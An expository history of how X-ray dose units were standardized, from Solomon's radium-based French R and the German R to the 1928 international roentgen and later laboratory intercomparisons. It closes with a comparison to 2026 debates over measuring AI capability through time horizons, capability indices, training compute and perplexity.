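Solomon's first definition did not specify the distance between the radium and the chamber or the material between them, both of which affect the ionization. In 1925 he specified a distance of 2 cm and a platinum filter 0.5 mm thick. The filter stops nearly all the fast electrons emitted by radium and its decay products and lets through most of the gamma rays, which are like X-rays but usually more penetrating.

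Solomon needed only 10 or 20 milligrams of radium to calibrate an instrument, not a whole gram, which cost about $70,000 around 1913, according to the National Bureau of Standards history. He slid a lead block with a hole in its side over the ionization chamber and hung the radium at a fixed distance from it. Leo Pariseau, a doctor from Montreal, had watched him do this at a meeting in Liège and described the procedure to American colleagues.

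Twenty milligrams of radium is a fiftieth of a gram, so it takes 50 seconds to produce the ionization of 1 French R. If this radium moves the electroscope's needle across part of its scale in 100 seconds, that part of the scale stands for 2 French R. An X-ray beam that moves the needle across the same part in 4 seconds delivers 30 French R a minute.

Radium was a useful reference because it hardly weakens over a working lifetime and, as Winawer and Sachs had already pointed out, most institutes and clinics owned some. Its amount was easy to verify. Marie Curie had prepared an international radium standard after a congress in Brussels in 1910, and it was kept just outside Paris. From December 1913 the national laboratories of Britain and the United States compared commercial radium with their own standards, which held 16 and 20 milligrams of radium chloride. A hospital could therefore buy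 radium of certified strength about ten years before the PTR had an electrical standard for X-rays.

The drawbacks lay in comparing radium with X-rays. One American doctor asked Pariseau whether Solomon measured the 2 cm between the radium and the chamber from the chamber's edge or its centre. Pariseau first thought it was from axis to axis, but said it was from the wall when the doctor asked again. The difference matters a great deal at such a short distance. If a chamber is 1 cm across, radium 2 cm from its wall is 2.5 cm from its centre, where the radiation is only 64 per cent as strong as at 2 cm.

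Radium was also dangerous to handle. Noah Dorsey, who compared radium samples at the American Bureau of Standards, had to give up the work in 1919 because of severe burns on his fingers and hands.

Pariseau thought that the method was very good for checking that an instrument still worked properly, but that it "means nothing as a true physical unit". In Göttingen, Küstner used radium only for such checks.

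### Why one conversion factor was not enough

Doctors could convert between the two units by taking 1 German R as equal to 2.25 French R, so a skin dose of 600 German R would be 1,350 French R. A German doctor who read the French figure as German R would give more than twice the intended dose, and a French doctor who read the German figure as French R would give less than half.

The American committee that had warned about impure graphite and horn in 1926 gave the same factor, but added that it changed with the wavelength of the rays, and so with their hardness. The reason is that Solomon's unit depended on his chamber. The number of French R in one German R is

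*q*(X) / *q*(Ra),

where *q*(X) is the charge that one German R of X-rays releases in the chamber, and *q*(Ra) is the charge that one gram of radium releases there in one second. The radium always emits the same rays, so *q*(Ra) stays fixed. But *q*(X) changes with the hardness of the beam unless the chamber walls absorb rays exactly as air does.

Solomon's chamber was made of graphite, which releases too few electrons in a soft beam, so *q*(X) falls. If *q*(X) falls by a fifth, the factor for converting French R to German R drops from 2.25 to 1.8. A reading of 1,350 French R then equals 750 German R, but a doctor who still divides by 2.25 will think he has given only 600.

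A chamber with air-like walls would have solved most of this problem. But a doctor with such a chamber could calibrate it directly in e.s.u. per cubic centimetre and would need radium only to check it.

### The London congress of July 1925

Behnken ended his 1924 lecture to the German society by naming international standardization as the next goal. The first opportunity came a year later, at the first International Congress of Radiology. According to the British Institute of Radiology's *Achievements of BIR*, the institute initiated and organised this meeting, which brought almost 500 specialists to London. The opening scientific session was almost entirely about units and standards.

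The physicist Sir William Bragg spoke first and divided the subject into three tasks. He said that physicists should define a unit, and that people with experience of X-rays and their medical use should then describe a standard apparatus for comparing instruments. He called the third task, relating the readings to the results of treatment, "entirely a hospital matter".

Bragg's distinction was useful because much of the earlier disagreement came from mixing the tasks together. The HED, for instance, used a patient's skin as the unit, the measuring apparatus and the result of the treatment at once. Doctors used it widely, though no society had formally adopted it. The distinction also made it possible to accept a unit based on air without expecting every clinic to own a free-air chamber. Glasser and Holthusen made this point in the discussion when they recommended keeping the standard instrument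 separate from those used on patients.

Béclère spoke for many doctors when he asked for "a practical precision". He argued that to repeat a treatment, a doctor had to know the quality and quantity of the radiation given. This modest aim mattered more to doctors than the physicists' attempt to find the energy absorbed in a cubic centimetre of a substance. Physicists would never be able to tell them how much energy each living cell absorbed, or what fraction of it caused a biological reaction.

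Béclère was right that a doctor can repeat a successful treatment without knowing what happens in each cell, but this was no argument for choosing radium over air as the basis for a unit, or skin over either. Doctors in different cities could repeat each other's treatments only if their units and instruments agreed, and at the time even the two units called R did not. Béclère himself considered the need to standardize existing apparatus the weak point of the ionization method.

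He also proposed that the congress set up an international committee to consider a common unit. Friedrich, whose Freiburg unit was the basis for the German R, supported the resolution, and the members passed it unanimously.

Speakers still promoted their own solutions. Glasser and the British physicist Sidney Russ favoured ionization chambers and described the ones they used. Lucien Mallet, a French radiologist, proposed another unit based on radium, to be determined under the same conditions as Solomon's. C. E. S. Phillips, who chaired the session, had to remind the audience that it had already left the choice to a committee.

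Phillips thought it impractical to name the members immediately, because the committee would have to be large and represent many countries. The congress instead appointed six people to organise the committee: Bragg as chairman, Phillips, Russ, Alfred Porter, Edwin Owen and Frank Hopwood. They were to write to the physical and radiological societies of the main countries and ask them to nominate representatives.

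All six members were British physicists. This kept the French and German inventors from choosing the people who would judge their units, and Britain had no electrical unit of its own to defend. Its National Physical Laboratory was still calibrating in terms of pastille colours. But the group included no doctors, although a third of Bragg's programme concerned hospitals.

### National preparations

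Germany was well ahead of other countries, with a unit, a standard chamber at a national laboratory and a vote by its radiologists. France had no national laboratory for this work, so Solomon kept the French standard at his hospital. The standard was a small chamber connected to a gold-leaf electroscope, which he calibrated with 20 milligrams of radium.

The German unit was adopted abroad partly because it came first. Fricke and Glasser, who had both emigrated to the United States, wrote in 1925 that they used it because it was "the only one which has been officially recognized by a roentgen-ray society".

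Shortly before the London congress, the Radiological Society of North America had decided to form its own standardization committee. Edwin Ernst, a radiologist from St. Louis, chaired the committee, which was to have at least three physicists and three radiologists. It recommended measuring X-rays by ionization and expressing the result in electrostatic units. The society adopted this recommendation, but only until an international unit was available. Ernst promised to follow whatever the international committee decided in 1928.

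The committee thought defining a unit was simple compared with finding a way to measure dose that ordinary clinics could use. It wanted the Bureau of Standards in Washington to keep a standard and calibrate portable instruments, but the Bureau had no money for this. In January 1926 Ernst went to see Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, who sent him to General Lord, the director of the budget.

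Ernst later recalled that three secretaries each warned him he had three minutes. Lord went on sorting his mail until Ernst dropped his watch on the desk and told him that they might both die of cancer and that a standard unit would improve their chances of a cure. The committee had asked for $60,000 to $70,000 for the first year, and the Bureau eventually received $30,000 a year.

The story may have been embellished in the decades before Ernst wrote it down. In it, he tells Lord about the coming congress in London, which had already taken place six months earlier. He also remembers telling Lord that the committee favoured a small *r* as the symbol, but the committee's reports of 1926 and 1928 use a capital.

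By 1927 the Bureau had accepted the electrostatic unit as the official American unit of X-ray intensity. Its definition matched Behnken's except for a small change in the temperature correction. But the Bureau could not yet measure the unit properly. When Taylor took over the work in July 1927, his predecessor, who was leaving that week, handed him a brass box about 20 cm square, modeled on Duane's chamber. Taylor's rough tests showed that its plates were too close together and too near the walls of the box, which made any standard based on it uncertain by about 25 per cent. Behnken visited that autumn with a small chamber, hoping to compare it with the Bureau's standard, but the Bureau had no suitable standard.

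On 10 March 1928 the American committee met in Washington to agree on what its delegates would propose to the next congress. It defined "one R" as the intensity of radiation that produces a saturated ionization current of 1 e.s.u. per cubic centimetre of air at 0 °C and 760 mm of mercury.

Duane was a member of the committee, and the unit it proposed, like his unit E of 1914, measured the strength of a beam. Ignoring the difference in air temperature, a beam of 2 R in the American sense, applied for five minutes, would give a dose of 600 R in the German sense. If both definitions had stayed in use, there would have been a third unit called R.

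### Forty people in Stockholm

The international committee adopted the roentgen as its unit at the second congress, held in Stockholm in July 1928. The members in London had chosen the Swedish radiologist Gösta Forssell to lead the congress, according to the International Society for the History of Radiology (ISHRAD, 2025).

Little is known about how the committee reached its decision. Taylor (1958), in *History of the International Commission on Radiological Units and Measurements (ICRU)*, reports that about 40 people attended, but that the membership in 1928 is not known. He names only the secretaries, Owen and Holthusen. The committee kept no formal minutes because it regarded its published report as a sufficient record. Taylor had been at the congress and later led the organisation for many years, so if he could not find a list of members, there probably was none.

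The rules allowed each country two delegates, ideally a physicist and a radiologist. About 50 countries took part in the congresses, so the committee could have had 100 members. Taylor writes that about three-quarters of those who came in the early years were primarily radiologists, and that eight or ten people did most of the work. He also remembered "an enormous amount of useless discussion", though there is no record of whether any of it in 1928 was about radium.

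Sources differ on when the committee was formed. The committee, now the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements (ICRU), dates its conception to London in 1925 and its official start to Stockholm in 1928, when it was called the International X-Ray Unit Committee. Taylor and ICRP both say it was formed in 1925. The later date seems more accurate, since the London congress only agreed to have a committee and appointed six people to find its members.

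### The wording of 1928

In three resolutions, the committee adopted an international unit of X-radiation, defined it as below, and named it the "Röntgen", with a small *r* as its symbol. English-speaking authors soon spelled it "roentgen". The definition is one long sentence, and most of its phrases each address a particular source of error.

The phrase "the quantity of X radiation" in the 1928 definition means that the unit measures a total amount, as the German R did, rather than the strength of a beam, as the Americans had proposed. "Quantity" avoided the German text's misleading reference to X-ray "energy", but it was vague. Thirty years later, even Taylor described the unit adopted at Stockholm as one of "X-ray intensity".

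The phrase "the secondary electrons are fully utilised" means that the electrons X-rays knock out of atoms must produce all their ions in air. If a chamber wall stops some of these electrons early, the user has to correct the reading.

The phrase "the wall effect of the chamber is avoided" excluded Solomon's graphite chamber as a primary standard, because much of its charge came from electrons that started in the graphite.

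The conditions **"atmospheric air at 0 °C"** and **"76 cm mercury pressure"** fix the amount of air. The room doesn't have to be cooled to freezing point, because the formula for the German R also works here with 273 in place of 291.

The words "one electrostatic unit of charge is measured at saturation current" mean that practically all the ions must reach the electrodes, as in the German definition. The full phrase is awkward because it refers to a "degree of conductivity" at which one measures a charge at a certain current. Conductivity, charge and current are three different electrical quantities, and only the charge determines the size of the unit.

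Holthusen later remarked that the wording was almost the same as that of the 1924 German definition. The table compares both definitions with the other proposals, using the usual factor of 2.25 to convert the French unit.

| Unit | Reference | Air temperature | Measures | Size in r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French R | Ionization from 1 g of radium in 1 second | Not given | Amount | About 0.47 |
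| German R | 1 e.s.u. in 1 cm³ of air | 18 °C | Amount | 1.066 |
| American proposal, March 1928 | 1 e.s.u. per second in 1 cm³ of air | 0 °C | Strength of beam | 1 r per second |
| International r | 1 e.s.u. in 1 cm³ of air | 0 °C | Amount | 1 |

The German proposal probably succeeded because it was the most complete and already had American support. Solomon seems to have accepted the result. By 1934 he chaired the executive subcommittee that prepared the committee's technical decisions.

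### The size of the roentgen

Air expands when it warms, so a cubic centimetre holds more air at 0 °C than at 18 °C. At the same pressure, the ratio is

(273 + 18) / 273 = 1.066.

The same beam therefore releases 6.6 per cent more charge in the colder cubic centimetre, and it takes less radiation to reach 1 e.s.u. there:

1 r = 273 / 291 = 0.938 German R.

The new unit was therefore about 6 per cent smaller than the old one, so a German dose of 600 R became 640 r. No surviving minutes explain the change, but physicists usually meant 0 °C by "normal" temperature, and the Americans had proposed that temperature four months earlier. Laboratories could convert exactly between the units, and the difference was smaller than the errors of some standard chambers. A doctor who overlooked the conversion would not have noticed the error, because the skin's response varied by more than 6 per cent between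 patients.

Stating the unit by mass removes the need to mention temperature and pressure. A cubic centimetre of dry air at 0 °C and 760 mm weighs 1.293 milligrams, and 1 e.s.u. is 3.336 × 10⁻¹⁰ coulomb, so

1 r = 3.336 × 10⁻¹⁰ coulomb / 1.293 × 10⁻⁶ kilogram = 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ coulomb per kilogram of air.

The European Nuclear Society gives the same value, written as 258 microcoulombs per kilogram. By the same calculation, the German R is 275 microcoulombs per kilogram.

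An exposure of 1 roentgen deposits roughly 0.0088 joule per kilogram of air, or 0.0088 Gy, based on about 34 electronvolts for each of the 2.08 × 10⁹ ion pairs in 1 e.s.u. The committee left energy out of the definition, so the size of the roentgen did not change when physicists improved their estimate of the energy per pair.

### Taylor's criticism

Taylor later called the definition "in reality, more a definition of a device than a physical quantity". Its phrases about the chamber walls and the saturation current describe how to build and operate an instrument, but not what property of the rays or the air the instrument is supposed to measure. In Bragg's terms, the committee had combined the unit with the standard apparatus.

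The criticism is fair, although the text did not prescribe a particular device. A laboratory could use a large free-air chamber or a smaller one with compressed air, provided it met the same conditions. These conditions were also what laboratories most needed to agree on in 1928, because their chambers' readings still differed by more than 10 per cent.

Taylor explained in a 1936 committee note that the definition of the roentgen could be read in two ways. Taken literally, it covers only the ions that form inside one cubic centimetre of air, whereas a free-air chamber measures all the ions produced by electrons that start in a known volume. With hard rays and a narrow beam, the two amounts can differ considerably. If 40 per cent of the ions form outside the beam, a chamber that collects 1 e.s.u. for each cubic centimetre of the beam shows 1 r, although only 0.6 e.s.u. forms inside that cubic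 centimetre.

This ambiguity did little harm at first because laboratories all used the free-air method. It became a practical problem in the 1930s, when higher tube voltages produced electrons with much longer paths. Taylor later admitted that the people who developed these measurements, himself included, had not really thought through the basic concepts, and that this caused confusion for a decade or more.

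The 1936 note also pointed out that the definition did not specify whether to include scattered rays. The problem Grebe had raised in London therefore remained, and two doctors using the same unit and the same beam could still report very different doses for the same treatment.

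## Comparing national standards and bringing the unit into clinics after 1928

The Stockholm definition listed the errors a laboratory had to avoid, but the text alone could not show whether it had avoided them. To measure a dose in roentgens, a laboratory had to determine a tiny charge, the area of a small hole, the length of a slice of air, and the temperature and pressure, and any of these could be wrong without a visible sign. Even Behnken at first overlooked the loss of ions in his compressed-air chamber. The most direct check was to measure the same beam with an instrument that someone else had built.

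### Behnken's trip to the United States

Behnken brought a small thimble chamber and a string electrometer, which shows charge by the movement of a fine conducting fibre. He planned to check the standards of Duane at Harvard, Glasser in Cleveland and the Bureau of Standards in Washington. Taylor's 1958 history dates this comparison to 1928. The later National Bureau of Standards history gives 1928 in one passage, but another places the visit in late 1927, with Behnken planning to report his results to American radiologists that December. The earlier date is more likely, since Taylor describes the visit as part of his first months in the job.

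A thimble chamber can carry a calibration from one laboratory to another. Suppose it agrees with the German standard in Berlin, then reads 11 R a minute in an American beam where the American standard reads 10. If the chamber's response did not change on the voyage, the American standard reads 9 per cent lower than the German one.

If Behnken had already corrected for the ions lost in his compressed-air chamber, Duane's chamber would have read 10 to 15 per cent below the German standard. Without that correction, the two could have agreed almost perfectly, because both read too low by similar amounts. Behnken evidently found a real difference, since his repairs to the American apparatus removed the remaining disagreement over the erythema dose.

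The Bureau in Washington had nothing suitable to compare, but Taylor learned a lot from Behnken about building a standard. Glasser's chamber in Cleveland was much better than Duane's, and its readings later agreed with the Bureau's to within a few per cent.

### A free-air chamber small enough to travel

By 1931 Taylor had a working standard and wanted to compare it with the European ones before the radiology congress in Paris that summer. He decided against using a thimble chamber because he would have had no good way to tell whether its calibration had changed. Ideally he would have taken the free-air chamber itself, but it was far too large and heavy. Its plates needed a wide empty space around them because a nearby lead box would distort the electric field.

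He found a solution in another of the Bureau's laboratories, where colleagues were building an instrument to measure about 100,000 volts from the force between two metal plates. The plates were 3 feet (0.9 m) apart, and the electric field between them bulged outwards. Chester Snow had corrected this with a row of discs, each with a hole in the middle, held at voltages that fell in steps from one plate to the other.

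Taylor instead strung thin aluminium wires around the open sides of his chamber. If one plate is at 2,000 volts and the other at zero, a wire halfway between them must be at 1,000 volts, the voltage at that point in a perfectly even field. With enough wires, the field inside stays even although the lead is only about an inch away. Most of the new chamber's dimensions were a quarter to a third of the old one's, and he could move it with one hand. Its readings agreed well with the large chamber's at tube voltages up to 180,000 volts.

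The rest of the equipment was less portable. It included a current-measuring system, a beam shutter linked to a stopwatch, and a 2,000-volt supply. Taylor also packed two sets of tracks on surveyors' tripods because he did not know what mountings he would find in Europe. Everything fitted into three boxes weighing 141 kg in total.

### Teddington, Berlin and Paris

Taylor went first to the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, where he worked with the physicist Walter Binks. *Lauriston Taylor* (Dimitrokali and Rentetzi, 2025) dates this first comparison of the American and British standards to June 1931.

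At about 100,000 volts the two chambers agreed closely almost at once. The next day, however, Taylor and Binks compared the parts of the two systems separately and found that they did not agree. Several errors had evidently cancelled out. The largest concerned the hole that admitted the beam to the British chamber, which was about 8 mm across. The British had simply drilled theirs in lead, while the Americans had polished theirs to a slight taper and measured it with a special gauge. The dose calculation uses the area of the hole, so an error of only 0.1 mm in the diameter changes the result by 2.5 per cent:

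(8.1 / 8.0)² = 1.025.

Once the area and several smaller errors were corrected, the standards agreed to within about 1 per cent. The comparison went only up to 143,000 volts, the highest voltage then available at Teddington.

In Berlin, Behnken had replaced his compressed-air chamber with a cylinder about 30 cm wide and 60 cm long. The German and American standards agreed closely from the start. Their final difference, at up to 180,000 volts, was a little over half a per cent, which was smaller than the uncertainty of about 1 per cent that Taylor gave for each standard.

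The Berlin result is especially convincing because the two laboratories also measured the current differently. Taylor balanced it with a known charge from a capacitor. Behnken balanced it with a current from a second chamber containing uranium oxide, whose radiation ionizes air at a steady rate. An error in one method would probably not have appeared in the other. (Taylor tried the uranium method when he got home, but his source behaved erratically and he gave it up.)

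Conditions in Paris were more awkward. Solomon's hospital had to take a treatment machine out of service for the measurements. The machine could not produce a horizontal beam, so Taylor set his track at a 40-degree slope and improvised the shielding. He and Solomon exposed their chambers at the same time, far enough apart that neither scattered rays into the other.

The two men used different units, so they could obtain only a ratio, about 2.2 French R to the roentgen at up to 190,000 volts. The older factor of 2.25 French R to the German R equals 2.11 French R to the roentgen, so the new ratio was about 4 per cent higher. A difference of this size is unsurprising because the ratio changed with the hardness of the rays. Solomon then announced that he accepted the free-air chamber as his fundamental standard, and the Bureau later sent him a copy of the one Taylor had brought.

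### The error that the laboratories shared

A comparison between two standards cannot reveal an error that affects both equally. One such error went unnoticed for about twenty years.

In 1950 G. E. Roth, of New Zealand's national laboratory, used a commercial thimble instrument to compare the standards of several countries and found differences of up to 10 per cent. His figures included a difference of about 3 per cent between the American and British standards with hard rays. Few people took them very seriously, but J. W. Boag found similar discrepancies in early 1953. L. A. W. Kemp then worked out how large the standard chambers needed to be and concluded that both standards should read a few per cent too low at high voltages, because their plates were too close together for all the electrons to finish their paths in air.

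Harold Wyckoff, who worked on standards at the Bureau, built a chamber with up to 20 cm between its plates and took it to Teddington in 1953. His measurements confirmed Kemp's prediction. Taylor's portable chamber had been satisfactory up to about 160,000 volts but read about 2 per cent too low at 200,000. Part of the Berlin comparison was therefore made at voltages where Taylor's chamber failed to collect some of the ions.

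Such trips were too expensive to make often. In the 1960s Wyckoff, Allisy and colleagues returned to a method like Behnken's, sending a pair of small chambers around the national laboratories of France, Germany, Britain and the United States for calibration. *Intercomparison of National Roentgen and Gamma Ray Exposure-Dose Standards* describes the work. Using two chambers helps reveal drift, because if one changes on the way, it no longer agrees with the other. The results matched some earlier direct comparisons to within about half a per cent.

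### What the Paris meeting recommended

Taylor reported his results to the 1931 congress and to the units committee, which met there with 39 members present. The committee kept the 1928 definition and decided to express beam strength in roentgens per second. It also recommended that the national laboratories agree on the general design of their standards and on the range of hardness over which each could be used. Taylor considered this the first substantial agreement on the basic features of such standards.

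A subcommittee of seven, including Friedrich, Solomon, Sievert and Taylor, was to work out the experimental methods. It also had to consider how to keep dose meters constant and how to relate X-ray doses to gamma-ray doses.

Taylor proposed that the committee adopt his chamber as the international standard, but he withdrew the proposal and later called it premature. The withdrawal was fortunate, because the chamber's 2 per cent error at 200,000 volts would have become part of the international standard. With separate standards, later physicists could compare the chambers and dispute the differences.

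In April 1933 Taylor's group was still preparing the specifications with the laboratories in Britain, Germany and France. The committee recognised the laboratories' written agreements at its next meeting, in Zurich in 1934.

### Calibrating a clinic's dose meter

A laboratory could introduce new errors when it calibrated a doctor's thimble chamber against its standard. The standard measured a beam about 1 cm wide, but a thimble chamber needed an even field of 5 to 10 cm. If the laboratory narrowed the beam too much to keep stray rays out of the standard, the beam weakened quickly from the middle towards the sides. The thimble chamber then received less radiation, on average, than the standard had measured.

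Some laboratories placed the standard and the clinic's meter at different distances from the tube and corrected for the difference with the inverse-square law, which assumes that the rays come from a single point. In a real tube some rays come from other parts of the target, so the correction could be wrong by several per cent. A laboratory with an excellent standard could therefore still calibrate a clinic's meter poorly.

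An X-ray tube's output could vary even after a good calibration. In 1924 the South Carolina Baptist Hospital told the Bureau that the output of its tubes varied by as much as 40 per cent, which its staff had discovered from patients' skin reactions. When American radiologists discussed standards in 1926, Kegerreis of Chicago said that calibrating to a tenth of a per cent was no use if the output then changed greatly during treatment. He wanted every doctor to have an instrument that could be read throughout the session.

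The committee issued its first rules for clinics at the Zurich meeting. Doctors were to state doses in roentgens and have a recognised laboratory test their meters periodically. Between tests, they were to check the meters against a fixed quantity of radium.

The rules also required doctors to state whether a figure was the "air dose", which excluded scattered rays, or the "effective dose", which included them.

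The doctor also had to record:

- the hardness of the rays and the filter
- the distance from the target to the skin
- the size and number of the irradiated areas
- the dose rate, the total time and the intervals between sessions.

### The HED and the pastille stay in use

The length of that list helps to explain why many doctors kept the HED. They knew from experience what reaction one HED produced, but they could not predict how skin would react to 600 r without also knowing most of the conditions. They had also recorded years of results in skin doses, which they could not simply convert to roentgens because the number of roentgens in an HED varied so much between clinics.

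Both units therefore remained in use. In his League of Nations report of August 1931, Wintz used fractions of the HED to describe his own experiments on divided doses but gave his safety limits in roentgens. Portmann argued in the same year that the erythema dose was "inconstant and indefinite", so doctors had probably not yet abandoned it.

Physicists also needed skin measurements to make the new unit useful. In 1926 the American standardization committee had reported that about 1,300 electrostatic units per cubic centimetre of fairly hard rays, measured on the skin with scattering included, produced a first-degree reaction. This is about 20 per cent more than the 1,080 R obtained by applying Grebe's correction to the German working value of 600 R. By 1933 the Bureau had nearly finished preparing to compare skin reactions under standard conditions, but it postponed the work when two manufacturers,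 short of money in the Depression, took back apparatus they had lent.

Pastilles had almost disappeared from American practice by 1927, but doctors in parts of Europe still used them. In Britain, Shanks relied on them to treat ringworm in 1931, and the *British Journal of Radiology* published a paper on the value of the pastille dose in roentgens as late as 1936. Judging by ICRP's current 3 Gy threshold for temporary hair loss, the dose at Tint B must have been at least about 300 r. No single figure could be right for every beam because the pastille and the air responded differently to beam hardness.

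### Extending the roentgen to gamma rays

The 1928 definition covered only X-rays, although many doctors who used X-rays also treated patients with gamma rays from radium. By the mid-1930s some X-ray tubes ran at about a million volts and produced rays as penetrating as some gamma rays, so there was little physical reason to measure the two in different units.

In Chicago in 1937, the committee redefined the roentgen as the quantity of X-rays or gamma rays for which the electrons released in 0.001293 grams of air produce, in air, ions carrying 1 e.s.u. of either sign. This mass of air fills one cubic centimetre under the conditions in the old definition, so the size of the unit did not change. The new wording also made clear that the ions an electron produces count towards the dose wherever they form, as long as the electron was released in the specified air.

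Laboratories then had to measure gamma rays in the new unit. These rays are so penetrating that an ordinary free-air chamber would have been a cube about 12 feet (3.7 m) on each side. Taylor instead put a smaller chamber in a 7-foot-long steel tank of compressed air. This time he allowed for the ions lost in dense air by measuring at several voltages and extrapolating. His source was about 500 milligrams of borrowed radium, which he shielded in the middle of a dustbin filled with lead shot. Binks, in Teddington, built a chamber about 10 feet on each side and used air at ordinary pressure.

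Both men wanted to know how many roentgens an hour one milligram of radium delivers at 1 cm, behind half a millimetre of platinum. Taylor's group obtained 8.16 and Binks 7.9. Five laboratories published values in 1938, ranging from 7.9 to 8.6, a spread of about 9 per cent. The laboratories shared a definition before their measurements fully agreed, as had happened with X-rays ten years earlier.

Taylor's figure also allows a rough check on the French R, which Solomon had defined by one gram of radium at 2 cm behind the same thickness of platinum. In one second this radium delivers

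8.16 × 1,000 / (2² × 3,600) = 0.57 r.

If the 2 cm was measured only to the wall of a chamber 1 cm across, its centre was 2.5 cm away and the result is 0.36 r. The Paris ratio of 2.2 makes the French R about 0.45 r, between the two results. Uncertainty about where Solomon's 2 cm ended could therefore account for the difference, though the graphite walls may also have contributed.

The roentgen still measured the charge released in air, not the energy absorbed in tissue. In 1953 the commission introduced a separate unit for absorbed energy, the rad, equal to 100 ergs per gram, or 0.01 Gy.

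## Comparison with the measurement of AI capability

In late 2026 some AI developers want to limit how capable their systems become until they understand them better, but capability has no agreed unit. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous collections of it. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for succeeding at tasks. At least four measures can describe how advanced a model is: the length of the tasks it can complete, a combined score on many tests, the amount of computation used to train it, and how well it predicts text.

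### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The time horizon is not how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

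Each model attempts about 230 tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In the version that METR (2026) describes, the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is *h* / 4^(1/*β*). Claude Opus 4.6, which the company Anthropic released in early 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours. With a *β* of 0.6, roughly what METR's figures imply, its 80 per cent horizon was only about 1.2 hours.

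*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

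### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, using item response theory, a method for comparing pupils who sat different exams. As the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, this makes it possible to score a model that has taken only some of the tests. In a common form of the method,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

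where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the difficulty of the test, and *α* how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results.

Only the difference between *C* and *D* matters, so adding 100 to both changes no prediction. Multiplying both by 10 and dividing *α* by 10 also leaves predictions unchanged. The zero and the size of the unit are therefore conventions. Epoch AI once put the yearly improvement of leading models at about 0.6 units. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives Epoch AI's figure on a later scale as 16.6 points.

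The scores also have a margin of error. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. At 16.6 points a year, that range spans about five months of progress.

### Training compute

Some laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier AI, as passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

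Developers can estimate compute before training begins, which makes it convenient to use in a law. But better methods can produce a more capable model from the same compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that in December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, stated that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, and often far less. These models included some that had advanced the state of the art. The Californian total also counts later training, but unless that adds a great deal of compute, a threshold that lawmakers intended for the most capable models misses many of them.

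### Perplexity as a basis for limits

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that developers could share. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If the tokens that actually follow had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*, and perplexity = e^loss.

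A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to guessing between two equally likely options. Lower values of both are better.

Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from this training in prediction. He expects major new abilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the resulting proposal, in which developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and stay within each one until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

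Anthropic's chief science officer replied twelve days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to it as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists Kaplan's objections:

- Loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning.
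- Developers can move the number by changing the training set-up or the format of the evaluation.
- A limit on loss would push development towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models support the first objection. The index in the table is Anthropic's version of Epoch's.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
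| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best, yet o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Loss also barely showed years of progress at OpenAI. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that perplexity, which is calculated from loss, differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Staff at METR still welcomed the release of the figures, and one thought perplexity a much better measure than compute because it reflects gains in efficiency.

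### Conditions missing from the number

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares AI measures with a thermometer. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in heat, but Lewis argues that no AI score has units of equal size, so we can't use one to tell whether progress is speeding up. This is a serious objection, but early thermometry had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at two fixed points could disagree in between. The parallels with X-ray dose below are inferences from the two histories, not arguments that Lewis or the other AI researchers made.

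A loss figure does not show how the model divides text, just as a pastille at Tint B did not show how hard the rays were. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, for a total loss of 1,170 each, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. The first has a loss of 0.90 per token and the second 0.69. They predict the passage equally well, but only the second model's loss is in the range where Pachocki expects major new abilities.

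Davidmanheim raised this objection because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff correctly replied that this difference was easy to adjust for. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes it, much as a fixed factor converts German R to roentgens.

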